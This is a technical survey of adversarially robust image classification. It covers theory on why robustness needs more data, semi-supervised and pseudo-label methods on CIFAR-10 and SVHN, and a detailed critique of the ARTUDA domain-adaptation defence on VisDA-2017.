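*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) opens with a wide residual network that overfit when trained with PGD on CIFAR-10. Under attack, the network classified nearly all its training images correctly, but only 47% of the test images. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%, so it was mainly the robustness that failed to carry over to new images.

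To find out whether this was a fault of the training method, they studied a problem simple enough to solve exactly. An input x has d coordinates and belongs to class y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. It is generated by

$$x = y\,\theta^{*} + \sigma z,$$

where θ\* is a fixed list of d numbers with Euclidean length √d, and z is standard normal noise. Each class is therefore a round cloud of points, centred on θ\* or −θ\*. The noise level σ may be as high as a constant times d^{1/4}, so in high dimensions a single coordinate can be almost pure noise, and a classifier has to combine many of them.

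One labelled example (x, y) is enough for ordinary accuracy. The classifier uses w = yx as its weights and predicts the class of a new input x′ from the sign of w·x′. Suppose d = 10,000, every entry of θ\* is 1, and σ = 5. Each weight is then 1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 5. The score w·x′ multiplied by the true class averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so errors are very rare.

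An attacker who can shift every coordinate by ε = 0.25 lowers this score by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute weights. Because the weights are mostly noise, their absolute values average about 4.07, and the attack removes about 10,170 from a score of about 10,000. The classifier is then wrong about half the time. Averaging yx over four labelled examples halves the noise in the weights, so the attack removes only about 5,400 and the classifier is still right on well over 99% of inputs.

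Averaging n examples reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√n, so the attack removes roughly εdσ/√n from a score of about d. The classifier is robust only if n is larger than about ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d when σ grows as d^{1/4}. When d is 100 million and σ is 50, one example is enough to train an accurate classifier, but a robust one needs more than a hundred examples.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other method can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, any learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d), which is hardly better than always predicting the same class. The proof uses only one fixed perturbation per class, so the attacker doesn't need to see the classifier.

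However, the number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the data. In a second model, every coordinate is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of the two values does not, because a small perturbation cannot change a coordinate's sign. MNIST images are nearly black and white, which may explain why robustness is much easier to achieve on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

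### One label in the Gaussian model

The bound counts examples, and the argument behind it is about averaging away noise in the inputs. It does not show that every example needs a label. Uesato and colleagues proved that in the same model one labelled example is enough, together with m unlabelled ones, where

$$m \ge c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

and c is a constant. The labelled example gives a base classifier, which assigns a pseudo-label ŷ to each unlabelled input. The average of ŷx then provides the weights of the final classifier, whose robust error is at most 1% with high probability. Up to a constant factor, this is the number of examples that Schmidt and colleagues' method needs with every label available.

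The pseudo-label makes the proof harder because ŷ depends on the noise in x, so the average no longer follows a normal distribution. Uesato and colleagues therefore bound the length of the average for all 2^m possible assignments of labels at once. This bound holds for any base classifier. The classifier's accuracy matters in the other part of the proof, which shows that the average points in nearly the same direction as θ\*.

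The theorem assumes that σ is at most d^{1/4}/32, which is less noise than in the example above and makes the base classifier very accurate. It also assumes that each class forms a single cloud, that the two clouds are mirror images, and that the unlabelled inputs come from the same clouds. Unlabelled inputs alone would then be enough to find the line through the two centres, but the label is needed to tell which end is +1.

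*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar theorem that allows a much worse base classifier, with an expected error of up to one third. If a share p of the pseudo-labels is correct, the wrong ones cancel some of the right ones, and the average contains (2p − 1)θ\* instead of θ\*. This vector is shorter but has the same direction, and a linear classifier's decisions depend only on the direction of its weights. The proof requires p to be only about 58%. However, the number of unlabelled inputs that the theorem shows to be sufficient is 72 times the number of labelled inputs in the corresponding supervised result.

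Wrong labels are harmless here because they are almost unrelated to the noise in the inputs. The base classifier's mistakes depend on the noise along just one of the d directions. If the classifier consistently mislabelled a recognisable group of inputs, such as all cats photographed from behind, the average could tilt away from θ\*, and more data would not correct the tilt.

### Unsupervised adversarial training

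Uesato and colleagues turned the idea into unsupervised adversarial training (UAT), a method for neural networks. Despite the name, UAT uses some labelled images and runs ordinary adversarial training on them. Its two versions differ in how they treat the unlabelled images.

With fixed targets, an ordinary classifier trained on the labelled images assigns a pseudo-label to each unlabelled one, and adversarial training then uses these pseudo-labels as if they were true labels. With online targets, the network's own current predictions serve as the targets. The loss is the consistency loss from virtual adversarial training, but with a ten-step attack. UAT++ adds the two losses.

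The online version has to treat the clean prediction as a constant in the outer step. When Uesato and colleagues let the update change that prediction too, and used no pseudo-labels, the network learned to give every class the same probability on unlabelled images. It still did well on its labelled training images, but its accuracy on clean test images was close to random guessing. TRADES also lets the update change the clean prediction, but it doesn't collapse on labelled images because the supervised loss rules out a constant answer there.

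For the main experiment, Uesato and colleagues set aside 10,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for validation. They kept the labels of 4,000 others and used up to 32,000 more without labels. They did the same with SVHN (Street View House Numbers), a dataset of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers, with 1,000 labelled and up to 60,000 unlabelled images. The attack was a 20-step iterative version of FGSM, with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ε = 0.01, or about 2.6/255, on SVHN. These are the robust accuracies with UAT++:

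| Training images | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 32.5% | 66.0% |
| Labelled and unlabelled images | 54.1% | 84.4% |
| The same images, all labelled | 55.5% | 86.2% |

Adding 32,000 unlabelled images to the 4,000 labelled ones raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21.6 points. Labelling them all would have added only another 1.4 points. Uesato and colleagues report that UAT++ captured over 95% of the improvement that labelling all the images would have given, but their accuracies give 94% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on SVHN. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 51.9% with 2,000 labels and 47.7% with 1,000.

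Most of the gain depended on a strong attack and on pseudo-labels. The online version alone gained 12.9 points on CIFAR-10, and a version of virtual adversarial training with a one-step attack gained about half as much. Fixed targets did considerably better than online targets on CIFAR-10 when there were many unlabelled images, but the two did about equally well on SVHN.

The absolute numbers are probably too high, because the attack was fairly weak. The best model in the paper, a larger one trained on more data, scored 63.65% under this attack but 56.30% under MultiTargeted, which targets each wrong class in turn with 20 random restarts per class. Comparisons between rows of the table are more reliable, since all the networks were tested with the same attack.

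### How accurate the pseudo-labels must be

Uesato and colleagues also tested how many wrong pseudo-labels the fixed-target version can tolerate. They removed the validation set from CIFAR-10 and split the remaining images in half. They used one half to train base classifiers and the other, with 4,000 labelled and 16,000 unlabelled images, for UAT. Training the base classifiers on 500 to 20,000 images gave error rates from 48% down to 7%. In a separate test, they changed randomly chosen labels to random wrong classes.

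Robust accuracy hardly changed as the base classifier's error rose from 7% to 23%. Even at 48% error, it was 6.3 points higher than when the network was trained without the unlabelled images. Random label errors did slightly less harm, with almost no effect up to 20% and a loss of less than ten points when half the labels were wrong. Clean accuracy was much more sensitive to the base classifier's error, falling by about 0.78 points for each additional point of error when the same pseudo-labels were used for ordinary training.

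They explain the difference using the two parts of robust error. Unlabelled images mainly help the network keep its predictions stable, and an image with the wrong label can still help with that. This is consistent with the bound relating robust error to the teacher's error, which limits the student only when its accuracy under attack is close to the teacher's accuracy on clean images. With only 4,000 labelled images, robust accuracy was 32.5%, so even a teacher that is right 52% of the time leaves room for improvement.

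In *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019) argued the opposite, that pseudo-label quality is the main obstacle. A classifier they trained on 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels labelled only about 73% of the unlabelled images correctly. They replaced it with two networks that learn from both labelled and unlabelled images. Each network is trained to agree with the other on the unlabelled images, so that one can correct the other's mistakes. Identical networks could not do this, so each also trains on adversarial examples made for the other, which keeps them different.

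This raised pseudo-label accuracy to between 80% and 90% on CIFAR-10, depending on the number of unlabelled images, and from about 82% to around 90% on SVHN. Adversarial training with the better labels gave clearly higher clean and robust accuracy. The two sets of results are partly compatible, because an error rate of 27% is just outside the range in which Uesato and colleagues found little effect. Zhang, Han and colleagues also used smaller networks and a larger share of pseudo-labelled training data, with up to 46,000 unlabelled images for 4,000 labelled ones.

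### Half a million scraped images

Removing labels from CIFAR-10 is an artificial test because people had already selected the images, following instructions to exclude line drawings and pictures with several objects, for example. 80 Million Tiny Images is a more realistic source of unlabelled data, since its images were gathered automatically from web searches for about 75,000 words. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of this collection, so the two are similar, but most of the collection shows things outside CIFAR-10's ten classes.

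Uesato and colleagues kept images from searches related to the ten classes and removed near-duplicates of test images. They then ranked the rest by the confidence of a classifier trained on the full CIFAR-10 dataset and took the top 20,000 for each class. With 4,000 labels and 32,000 of these images, robust accuracy was 48.6%, which is 5.5 points less than with unlabelled CIFAR-10 images but 16 points more than with no unlabelled images. This result is somewhat optimistic, because someone with only 4,000 labels could not have filtered the images so well.

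Carmon and colleagues used the same collection on a larger scale. Their method, robust self-training, is close to UAT with fixed targets, but uses the TRADES loss instead of standard adversarial training:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to assign pseudo-labels to the unlabelled images.
3. Train a new network with TRADES on both sets, with a weight that controls how much the unlabelled images count.

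To choose the images, they trained a classifier with an eleventh class for everything that does not belong in CIFAR-10. They selected 50,000 images per class, or 500,000 in all, and added them to the 50,000 labelled training images. The resulting network scored 62.5% under the strongest of several PGD and other attacks at ε = 8/255, compared with 55.4% for the original TRADES model. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 89.7% compared with 84.9%. Ordinary self-training on the same images reached 96.4% on clean images and 0% under attack, so the extra data helps robustness only if training includes an attack.

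The seven-point gain appeared only under PGD attacks. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack, robust self-training scored 64.9% and TRADES 65.0% on a sample of 1,000 test images. To measure robustness without relying on any particular attack, Carmon and colleagues also trained networks with random noise and classified each test image by a majority vote over many noisy copies. This procedure, called randomised smoothing, guarantees that no perturbation below a certain size can change the result (up to a small probability of error in the vote). The unlabelled images raised guaranteed accuracy at ε = 2/255 from 58.6% to 63.8%.

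SVHN comes with 531,000 extra labelled images, which allowed a direct comparison between training with and without their labels. At ε = 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% with only the 73,000 images of the main training set, 86.0% with the extra images but not their labels, and 86.4% with the labels as well. The extra images therefore added 10.7 points without their labels, and including the labels added another 0.4.

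On CIFAR-10, a network trained with 8,000 labelled images, the other 42,000 images without their labels, and the 500,000 scraped images, also unlabelled, beat a network trained on all 50,000 labels. Here too, the researchers had already used CIFAR-10 labels to select the scraped images.

### What later work has added

Recent work has improved considerably on these methods when few labels are available. Zhang, Wu and Yang (2025) introduced WSCAT in *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data* and tested it with 4,000 labelled and 46,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images. All the results below are for the same wide residual network, with an AutoAttack budget of 8/255.

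| Method | Uses unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| TRADES | No | 59.0% | 25.4% |
| Mean Teacher | Yes | 88.0% | 0.0% |
| Robust self-training | Yes | 73.2% | 42.9% |
| WSCAT | Yes | 80.9% | 52.2% |

For comparison, the 2017 method of Mądry and colleagues, which uses more than ten times as many labels, reaches 44.04% in the same test on the RobustBench leaderboard.

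WSCAT changes both the pseudo-labels and the attack. The pseudo-labels come from Mean Teacher, a semi-supervised method in which the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The attack maximises the KL divergence used in TRADES plus a term that grows as the perturbed image's features become less similar to those of other images the network currently places in the same class. This second term uses only predicted classes, so it also works on unlabelled images. Zhang, Wu and Yang argue that ordinary attacks leave some fragile features untouched, and that the network can keep relying on them.

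Both changes raised the combined score, which is the harmonic mean of clean accuracy and accuracy under four attacks. Robust self-training scored 49.2. The new attack scored 54.9 with pseudo-labels from an ordinary classifier and 59.4 with Mean Teacher labels. The two labelling models' accuracies on test images suggest that the Mean Teacher labels reduced the pseudo-label error rate from about 21% to 12%, a range in which Uesato and colleagues had found almost no effect on robustness. Some of the improvement may be in clean accuracy, which the combined score includes.

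Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, tried to use fewer images by selecting the ones that matter most, which they expected to lie near the boundaries between classes. They clustered the unlabelled images' features with k-means and picked the images almost equally far from the two nearest cluster centres. They mixed these with randomly chosen images because training only on borderline images led to overfitting.

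With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, adding the 500,000 scraped images raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.2% to 58.6%. Adding a selected fifth of them gave 57.8%, while a random fifth gave 54.2%. Training took about 15 hours with the selected fifth and 28.5 with the full set. On SVHN, a selected tenth of the extra images gave accuracy within 0.1 points of the full set's.

The unlabelled images can also be synthetic. A diffusion model can learn without labels to turn random noise into images like those in its training set. A classifier then supplies pseudo-labels, as it does for scraped images. Ghosh and colleagues reached 58.4% accuracy under AutoAttack with one million synthetic images, almost the same as with the 500,000 scraped ones. Generating the million images took about four hours on one A100 processor, but a hundred million would take 16 days.

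*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports 67.3% accuracy under AutoAttack with up to 50 million generated images and a network of the same size. Using the diffusion model's internal features as an additional training signal raised this to 67.9%, and clean accuracy from 92.4% to 93.2%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the quality of the images matters as well as their number. Researchers often measure quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features of generated and real images. These scores come from training with all the original labels, so they show how far extra images can improve a well-labelled dataset, rather than how few labels are enough.

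### Where the gains shrink

With few labels, robust accuracy is lower on harder datasets. Zhang, Wu and Yang also tested WSCAT on CIFAR-100 and on 100 classes of ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels, with 10,000 labels for each dataset. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 21.9% on CIFAR-100 and 7.3% on the ImageNet classes, compared with 16.6% and 3.7% for robust self-training. Mean Teacher, the source of the pseudo-labels, had a clean accuracy of 66.8% on CIFAR-100 and 45.5% on the ImageNet classes, compared with 88.0% on CIFAR-10. Its errors limit what the student can learn, but they can't be the only cause of the lower robust accuracy, because robust accuracy is lower on these datasets even with all the labels.

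Images that belong to none of the classes also reduce the gains. Carmon and colleagues analysed this in the Gaussian model by replacing some of the unlabelled inputs with pure noise. If only a share α of the inputs is relevant, the method needs 1/α times as many relevant inputs and therefore 1/α² times as many in total, which is four times as many when half are irrelevant. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, robust self-training still gave a noticeable improvement when half of the scraped images were random.

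Adding more scraped images can reduce robustness. When Uesato and colleagues increased their scraped set from 200,000 to 500,000 images by accepting less certain ones, accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack fell from 53.35% to 48.99%, below the 52.58% that TRADES reached without any scraped images. They attributed the drop to images from outside the CIFAR-10 distribution. Carmon and colleagues did not have this problem with 500,000 images, possibly because their selection classifier had learned to reject irrelevant ones.

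Even relevant images with good pseudo-labels may not fully replace images from the test distribution. Ghosh and colleagues reduced the number of labelled CIFAR-10 images and, unlike the earlier studies, dropped the rest instead of keeping them as unlabelled data. The only unlabelled images were 50,000 selected from the scraped set. In one series of tests, CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and text from the internet, supplied the pseudo-labels. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86.8% in every test. The last column is for PGD with ε = 0.031.

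| Labelled CIFAR-10 images | Clean accuracy | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 83.9% | 40.5% |
| 5,000 | 85.3% | 43.2% |
| 10,000 | 85.6% | 47.7% |
| 50,000 | 86.5% | 57.4% |

The same model assigns the pseudo-labels in every row, so its quality, which Ghosh and colleagues stress, can't explain the differences between rows. With 500 labels, replacing CLIP with a classifier eight points less accurate lowered robust accuracy by only 0.7 points. The 17-point loss in robust accuracy between the last row and the first seems to come mainly from having fewer real CIFAR-10 images. Clean accuracy fell by less than three points, so robustness appears to be more sensitive than clean accuracy to a small difference between training and test images.

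The same group ran a medical test with a larger difference of this kind. They combined 852 labelled chest X-rays, half from patients with Covid-19, with 5,910 unlabelled X-rays from another collection, in which 73% of the images were positive. With ε = 0.1, robust accuracy on test images from the labelled collection reached 58% under PGD. Since the two classes were equally common, a classifier that always gave the same answer would have scored about 50%.

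The method therefore works best with an accurate base classifier and unlabelled images that show the same classes and closely resemble the test images. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the classes are the same, but every labelled image comes from a different domain, so the base classifier is less accurate on the target.

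## VisDA-2017: carrying adversarial training to an unlabelled domain

In VisDA-2017, the labelled images are computer renderings, but the classifier has to work on unlabelled photographs. Lo and Patel tried the obvious ways of adapting adversarial training to this setting one at a time, and combined those that worked into ARTUDA (adversarially robust training for unsupervised domain adaptation). ARTUDA was published in 2022 and was, to their knowledge, the first defence based on adversarial training to protect adapted networks against white-box attacks. It has scored lower in later tests by other groups, but the experiments that led to it are still useful because most change only one part of the training loss.

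### DANN with an attack added

All the experiments start from DANN with a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network. If x_s is a rendering with label y_s and x_t is a photograph, the loss of undefended DANN is

$$L_{CE}(x_s, y_s) + L_{DA}(x_s, x_t).$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the renderings. The discriminator maximises the second term, and the feature extractor minimises it:

$$L_{DA}(x_s, x_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log D(F(x_s))\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 - D(F(x_t))\right)\right],$$

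where F(x) is the image's features and D is the probability the discriminator assigns to "source". A perfect discriminator gives a value of 0, and one that always answers one half gives about −1.39.

The table shows the first set of variants. A tilde marks a perturbed image, and ŷ_t is a pseudo-label for a photograph. The last two columns give accuracy on clean photographs and on photographs attacked with FGSM at ε = 3/255.

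| Defence | Loss | Clean | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $L_{CE}(x_s, y_s) + L_{DA}(x_s, x_t)$ | 73.2% | 21.2% |
| Attack on renderings only | $L_{CE}(\tilde{x}_s, y_s) + L_{DA}(\tilde{x}_s, x_t)$ | 62.9% | 27.1% |
| Fixed pseudo-labels | $L_{CE}(x_s, y_s) + L_{CE}(\tilde{x}_t, \hat{y}_t) + L_{DA}(x_s, \tilde{x}_t)$ | 33.1% | 27.1% |
| Consistency, L1 | $L_{CE}(x_s, y_s) + L_{1}(\tilde{x}_t, x_t) + L_{DA}(x_s, \tilde{x}_t)$ | 56.2% | 15.8% |
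| Consistency, L2 | $L_{CE}(x_s, y_s) + L_{2}(\tilde{x}_t, x_t) + L_{DA}(x_s, \tilde{x}_t)$ | 51.3% | 26.0% |
| Consistency, KL | $L_{CE}(x_s, y_s) + L_{KL}(\tilde{x}_t, x_t) + L_{DA}(x_s, \tilde{x}_t)$ | 67.1% | 35.0% |

Lo and Patel used FGSM for both training and testing at this stage, which makes the last column hard to interpret. Undefended DANN has 21.2% accuracy under FGSM but 0.0% under 20-step PGD with the same budget. A network trained on FGSM examples can also learn to handle only those examples, as one trained by Mądry and colleagues did on CIFAR-10. So the table is better evidence that some variants fail than that the others are robust.

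### Attacking only the renderings

The simplest option is to run ordinary adversarial training on the source domain, where every label is available and correct. This raised accuracy under FGSM by 5.9 points and lowered clean accuracy by 10.3. Lo and Patel had expected the domain shift to keep the gain small, since a network can be robust on renderings without being robust on photographs. But they did not report robust accuracy on renderings, so their result does not show whether the network became robust there.

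In *DART*, Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues (2024) trained networks against PGD with ε = 2/255 on source images alone, without domain alignment, and averaged the results over both directions of VisDA-2017 (renderings to photographs and the reverse). Accuracy under PGD was 47.8% on the source domain and 29.8% on the target. Clean accuracy fell by a similar proportion, from 60.7% to 36.2%. In both domains, about four fifths of the correctly classified images withstood the attack, so accuracy under PGD was lower on the target mainly because the networks classified fewer clean images correctly.

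The loss in the table includes domain alignment, which is meant to fix this. However, it aligns perturbed renderings with clean photographs, so the network never sees a perturbed photograph during training. When Wang and colleagues trained on renderings and tested on photographs, adding this kind of alignment raised clean accuracy from 19.0% to 48.0%, but accuracy under AutoAttack only from 17.2% to 18.5%.

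### Fixed pseudo-labels

Lo and Patel needed labels to attack the photographs during training, so they used an undefended DANN to give each one a pseudo-label. They took the idea from ASSUDA, a method for semantic segmentation (assigning a class to every pixel) whose developers had tested it only against black-box attacks. Accuracy under FGSM was no better than when they attacked only the renderings, and clean accuracy fell by 40 points. Lo and Patel believed errors in the pseudo-labels were the cause.

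Those errors cannot be the whole explanation. If the labelling network was as accurate as the undefended DANN in the table, about 27% of its labels were wrong, and a student that copied every label would still have had 73.2% clean accuracy. This student had 33.1%, so it must have failed to learn correct pseudo-labels for at least 40% of the clean photographs. On CIFAR-10, Uesato and colleagues improved robustness even with a labelling network that was wrong 48% of the time.

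The lack of clean photographs in the loss does not seem to explain the low clean accuracy, because the KL variant uses clean photographs only as a source of fixed targets and still reached 67.1%. Label leaking is also an unlikely explanation, because a network that relied on it should do better under FGSM than without an attack, and this one did worse.

The comparison with the KL variant cannot settle the question because the pseudo-labels are hard, fixed and produced by another network, while the KL targets are soft, change during training and come from the network itself. Later results also make it unlikely that label noise is the main cause. Wang and colleagues reached 57.5% under AutoAttack on the VisDA-2017 photographs with fixed pseudo-labels from DANN, and *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation Without Source Data* (Agarwal et al., 2022) also reports that pseudo-labels from a non-robust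 network worked surprisingly well. Even so, *A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists noisy pseudo-labels among the main obstacles.

### Choosing the consistency loss

The last three rows of the table replace the pseudo-labels with a consistency loss. As in virtual adversarial training, the update treats the clean output as a constant. (The KL gradient vanishes at the clean image, so a one-step attack also needs a random start or some other small difference between the two outputs.)

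The L1 and L2 losses measure the difference between logits, and KL divergence measures the difference between probabilities. Only KL divergence worked well. It raised accuracy under FGSM by 13.8 points and lowered clean accuracy by 6.1, whereas the L1 variant was less robust than a network with no defence. Lo and Patel concluded that the choice of loss is critical but did not explain why.

One likely reason is that logits can change without affecting the predicted probabilities. Suppose a photograph has logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes, and a perturbation changes them to 5, 4 and 3. The absolute differences add up to 9, but the probabilities are the same, so the KL divergence is zero. An attack that maximises a logit distance can use its perturbation budget on these harmless changes, and the outer step then trains the network to prevent them.

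The comparison may also be unfair to L1 and L2. The losses have different scales, but all three appear in the objective with a weight of 1. In a separate test of the nearly finished method, Lo and Patel varied the weight on the KL term:

| Weight on KL | Clean | FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 68.9% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 66.1% | 39.3% |
| 1 | 69.0% | 41.1% |
| 2 | 66.5% | 48.5% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 54.4% |

If the weight alone can change accuracy under FGSM by 21 points, L1 and L2 might have done much better at other settings.

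These results also suggest that increasing robustness doesn't reduce clean accuracy, which would be unusual. When Zhang and colleagues raised the corresponding weight in TRADES on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by almost ten points. But the networks in this table, too, were trained on FGSM examples and tested only against FGSM, so some of the gain may be specific to that attack.

### Aligning clean and perturbed photographs

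The KL variant aligns renderings only with perturbed photographs. Lo and Patel then varied which images they aligned. In some versions they also trained on perturbed renderings, which adds the term L_CE(x̃_s, y_s). All the versions below include the cross-entropy on clean renderings and the KL term.

| Alignment terms | Perturbed renderings | Clean | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_{DA}(x_s, \tilde{x}_t)$ | No | 67.1% | 35.0% |
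| $L_{DA}(x_s, x_t)$ | No | 67.3% | 27.5% |
| $L_{DA}(x_s, x_t) + L_{DA}(x_s, \tilde{x}_t)$ | No | 73.0% | 39.4% |
| $L_{DA}(x_s, x_t) + L_{DA}(\tilde{x}_s, \tilde{x}_t)$ | Yes | 63.4% | 41.6% |
| $L_{DA}(x_s, \tilde{x}_t) + L_{DA}(\tilde{x}_s, x_t)$ | Yes | 62.8% | 42.3% |
| All four pairs | Yes | 61.3% | 41.6% |

Adding clean photographs to the alignment (third row) raised clean accuracy by 5.9 points and accuracy under FGSM by 4.4, compared with the first row. The second gain surprised Lo and Patel, because in supervised adversarial training, improving either clean accuracy or robustness usually lowers the other. Their explanation is that the prediction on the clean photograph replaces the label, so the KL term is only as useful as that prediction is accurate. Aligning clean photographs with labelled renderings should make more of these predictions correct.

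The figures fit this explanation. The attack lowered accuracy by 32.1 points in the first version and by 33.6 in the third, so the network's predictions did not become more stable. The network was more robust because it gave more correct answers before the attack.

However, aligning only the clean photographs (second row) gave almost the same clean accuracy as aligning only the perturbed ones, and much lower accuracy under FGSM. If clean alignment directly improved the clean predictions, it should have raised clean accuracy here too. Lo and Patel concluded that the perturbed photographs also need a direct link to the labelled renderings. The combined version may also have benefited from its second alignment term, which gives alignment more weight in the total loss. Doubling the weight of a single term would have tested this.

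Adding perturbed renderings to the training data raised accuracy under FGSM by another 2.2 to 2.9 points but lowered clean accuracy by 9.6 to 11.7 points, so Lo and Patel left them out.

### Which images share a batch

The final experiment kept the loss the same and changed how the images were grouped. This matters because ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation. During training, each such layer subtracts a feature's average over the batch and divides by its standard deviation, so the numbers computed for a photograph depend on the other images in its batch. Lo and Patel compared four groupings:

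| Batches | Clean | FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Renderings and clean photographs; perturbed photographs | 73.0% | 39.4% |
| Renderings; clean and perturbed photographs | 68.2% | 37.0% |
| Three separate batches | 68.2% | 35.5% |
| Everything in one batch | 69.0% | 41.4% |

They argue that when renderings and photographs share a batch, information from the labelled domain reaches the photographs through the shared averages. This would favour the first and last groupings, which did best. They attribute the first grouping's high clean accuracy partly to keeping clean and perturbed photographs apart, since the two have different feature statistics.

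A mismatch between training and testing could also contribute. During testing, batch normalisation normally uses running averages collected in training. Suppose a feature averages 2 on renderings and 6 on photographs, with a variance of 1 in each domain. If the domains have separate batches, normalisation shifts both averages to 0 during training. The running statistics are then a mean of about 4 and a variance of about 1, so photographs average about +2 in testing, a shift that the later layers did not receive in training. If the domains share a batch, the mean is 4 and the variance is 5, and photographs average about +0.9 in both training and testing.

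The smaller differences in the table may be noise, since clean accuracy varied by almost three points without any trend in the test of KL weights. Lo and Patel chose the single batch for ARTUDA, which had four points lower clean accuracy but two points higher accuracy under FGSM. They considered the first grouping a reasonable alternative.

### ARTUDA against stronger attacks

The complete loss is

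$$L_{CE}(x_s, y_s) + L_{KL}(\tilde{x}_t, x_t) + L_{DA}(x_s, x_t) + L_{DA}(x_s, \tilde{x}_t),$$

with all the images in one batch. For the main evaluation, Lo and Patel replaced FGSM in training with three-step PGD at ε = 3/255. They compared ARTUDA with standard adversarial training and TRADES, which apparently both ran on the labelled source images. Besides VisDA-2017, they used one of the six Office-31 tasks (digital SLR to webcam) and one of the twelve Office-Home tasks (artistic images to clip art).

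| Dataset | Defence | Clean | FGSM | 3-step PGD | MultAdv | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisDA-2017 | None | 73.2% | 21.2% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 58.3% |
| | Standard | 60.5% | 34.6% | 21.3% | 7.8% | 59.1% |
| | TRADES | 64.0% | 42.1% | 29.7% | 16.4% | 62.6% |
| | ARTUDA | 65.5% | 52.5% | 44.3% | 27.3% | 65.1% |
| Office-31 | None | 98.0% | 52.7% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 95.0% |
| | Standard | 95.3% | 91.8% | 68.2% | 31.4% | 95.3% |
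| | TRADES | 88.4% | 85.3% | 66.4% | 28.2% | 88.2% |
| | ARTUDA | 96.5% | 95.2% | 92.5% | 77.1% | 96.5% |
| Office-Home | None | 54.5% | 26.4% | 4.7% | 2.0% | 53.1% |
| | Standard | 42.5% | 38.8% | 36.0% | 21.7% | 43.0% |
| | TRADES | 49.3% | 45.1% | 41.6% | 22.5% | 49.4% |
| | ARTUDA | 54.0% | 49.5% | 41.3% | 21.6% | 53.9% |

MultAdv multiplies pixel values by small factors instead of adding to them. The black-box attack computes perturbations on a smaller undefended DANN and applies them to the network being tested. A fifth attack, iterative FGSM with momentum, gave results within two points of PGD's throughout.

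ARTUDA did best under every attack on VisDA-2017 and Office-31. On Office-Home, TRADES was slightly more robust to the iterative attacks, by 0.3 points under PGD, 1.7 under the momentum attack and 0.9 under MultAdv. ARTUDA had higher clean accuracy there but lost 12.7 points under PGD, while TRADES lost 7.7.

A three-step attack is fairly weak. Under 20-step PGD on VisDA-2017, accuracy fell from 44.3% to 40.7% for ARTUDA, from 29.7% to 19.4% for TRADES, and from 21.3% to 13.3% for standard adversarial training. ARTUDA's lead therefore grew. ARTUDA also worked with two other adaptation methods, reaching 34.4% with JAN, which aligns several layers jointly, and 43.6% with CDAN, whose discriminator also uses the predicted classes.

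Lo and Patel also checked for signs that the network resisted attacks only by masking its gradients. Iterative attacks did more damage than one-step attacks, white-box attacks did more than black-box ones, and attacks with no limit on perturbation size reduced accuracy to 0% on all three datasets. These results are expected when gradients are not masked.

The overall figure for VisDA-2017 doesn't show how widely accuracy varied between classes. Under three-step PGD, ARTUDA correctly classified 75.0% of the planes and 66.4% of the motorcycles, but only 25.9% of the cars, 9.2% of the skateboards and 7.8% of the trucks. Cars make up almost a fifth of the photographs.

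### Later tests of ARTUDA

Wang and colleagues retested ARTUDA on the same transfer from renderings to photographs, with a smaller budget of 2/255. This should have raised its scores above those in the original paper, but they were lower: 45.2% clean accuracy, 32.5% under 20-step PGD and 31.9% under AutoAttack. The small gap between the last two figures suggests that ARTUDA's robustness does not depend on hidden gradients. But the results varied a lot across the three runs, with a standard error of 4.8 points for clean accuracy. In the group's other tests, ARTUDA's clean accuracy collapsed at a larger budget.

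The two studies are not directly comparable. Wang and colleagues froze the batch-normalisation layers, which removed the effect on which Lo and Patel had based their choice of batches. They also started every method from a trained DANN and chose the settings using a small labelled sample of target images. Even with that help, ARTUDA's clean accuracy was 22 points lower than that of their undefended DANN. In Lo and Patel's original experiments, the difference was less than eight points.

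Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation*, tested ARTUDA on all the Office-31 and Office-Home tasks. On the Office-31 task that Lo and Patel had chosen, it reached 88.8% clean accuracy and 86.6% under AutoAttack. That task is one of the two easiest, since both domains consist of photographs taken in an office. On the four tasks that involve Amazon product images, clean accuracy ranged from 42.9% to 60.0%, and accuracy under AutoAttack from 33.1% to 45.6%. Over the twelve Office-Home tasks, ARTUDA averaged 42.3% clean accuracy and 25.9% under AutoAttack.

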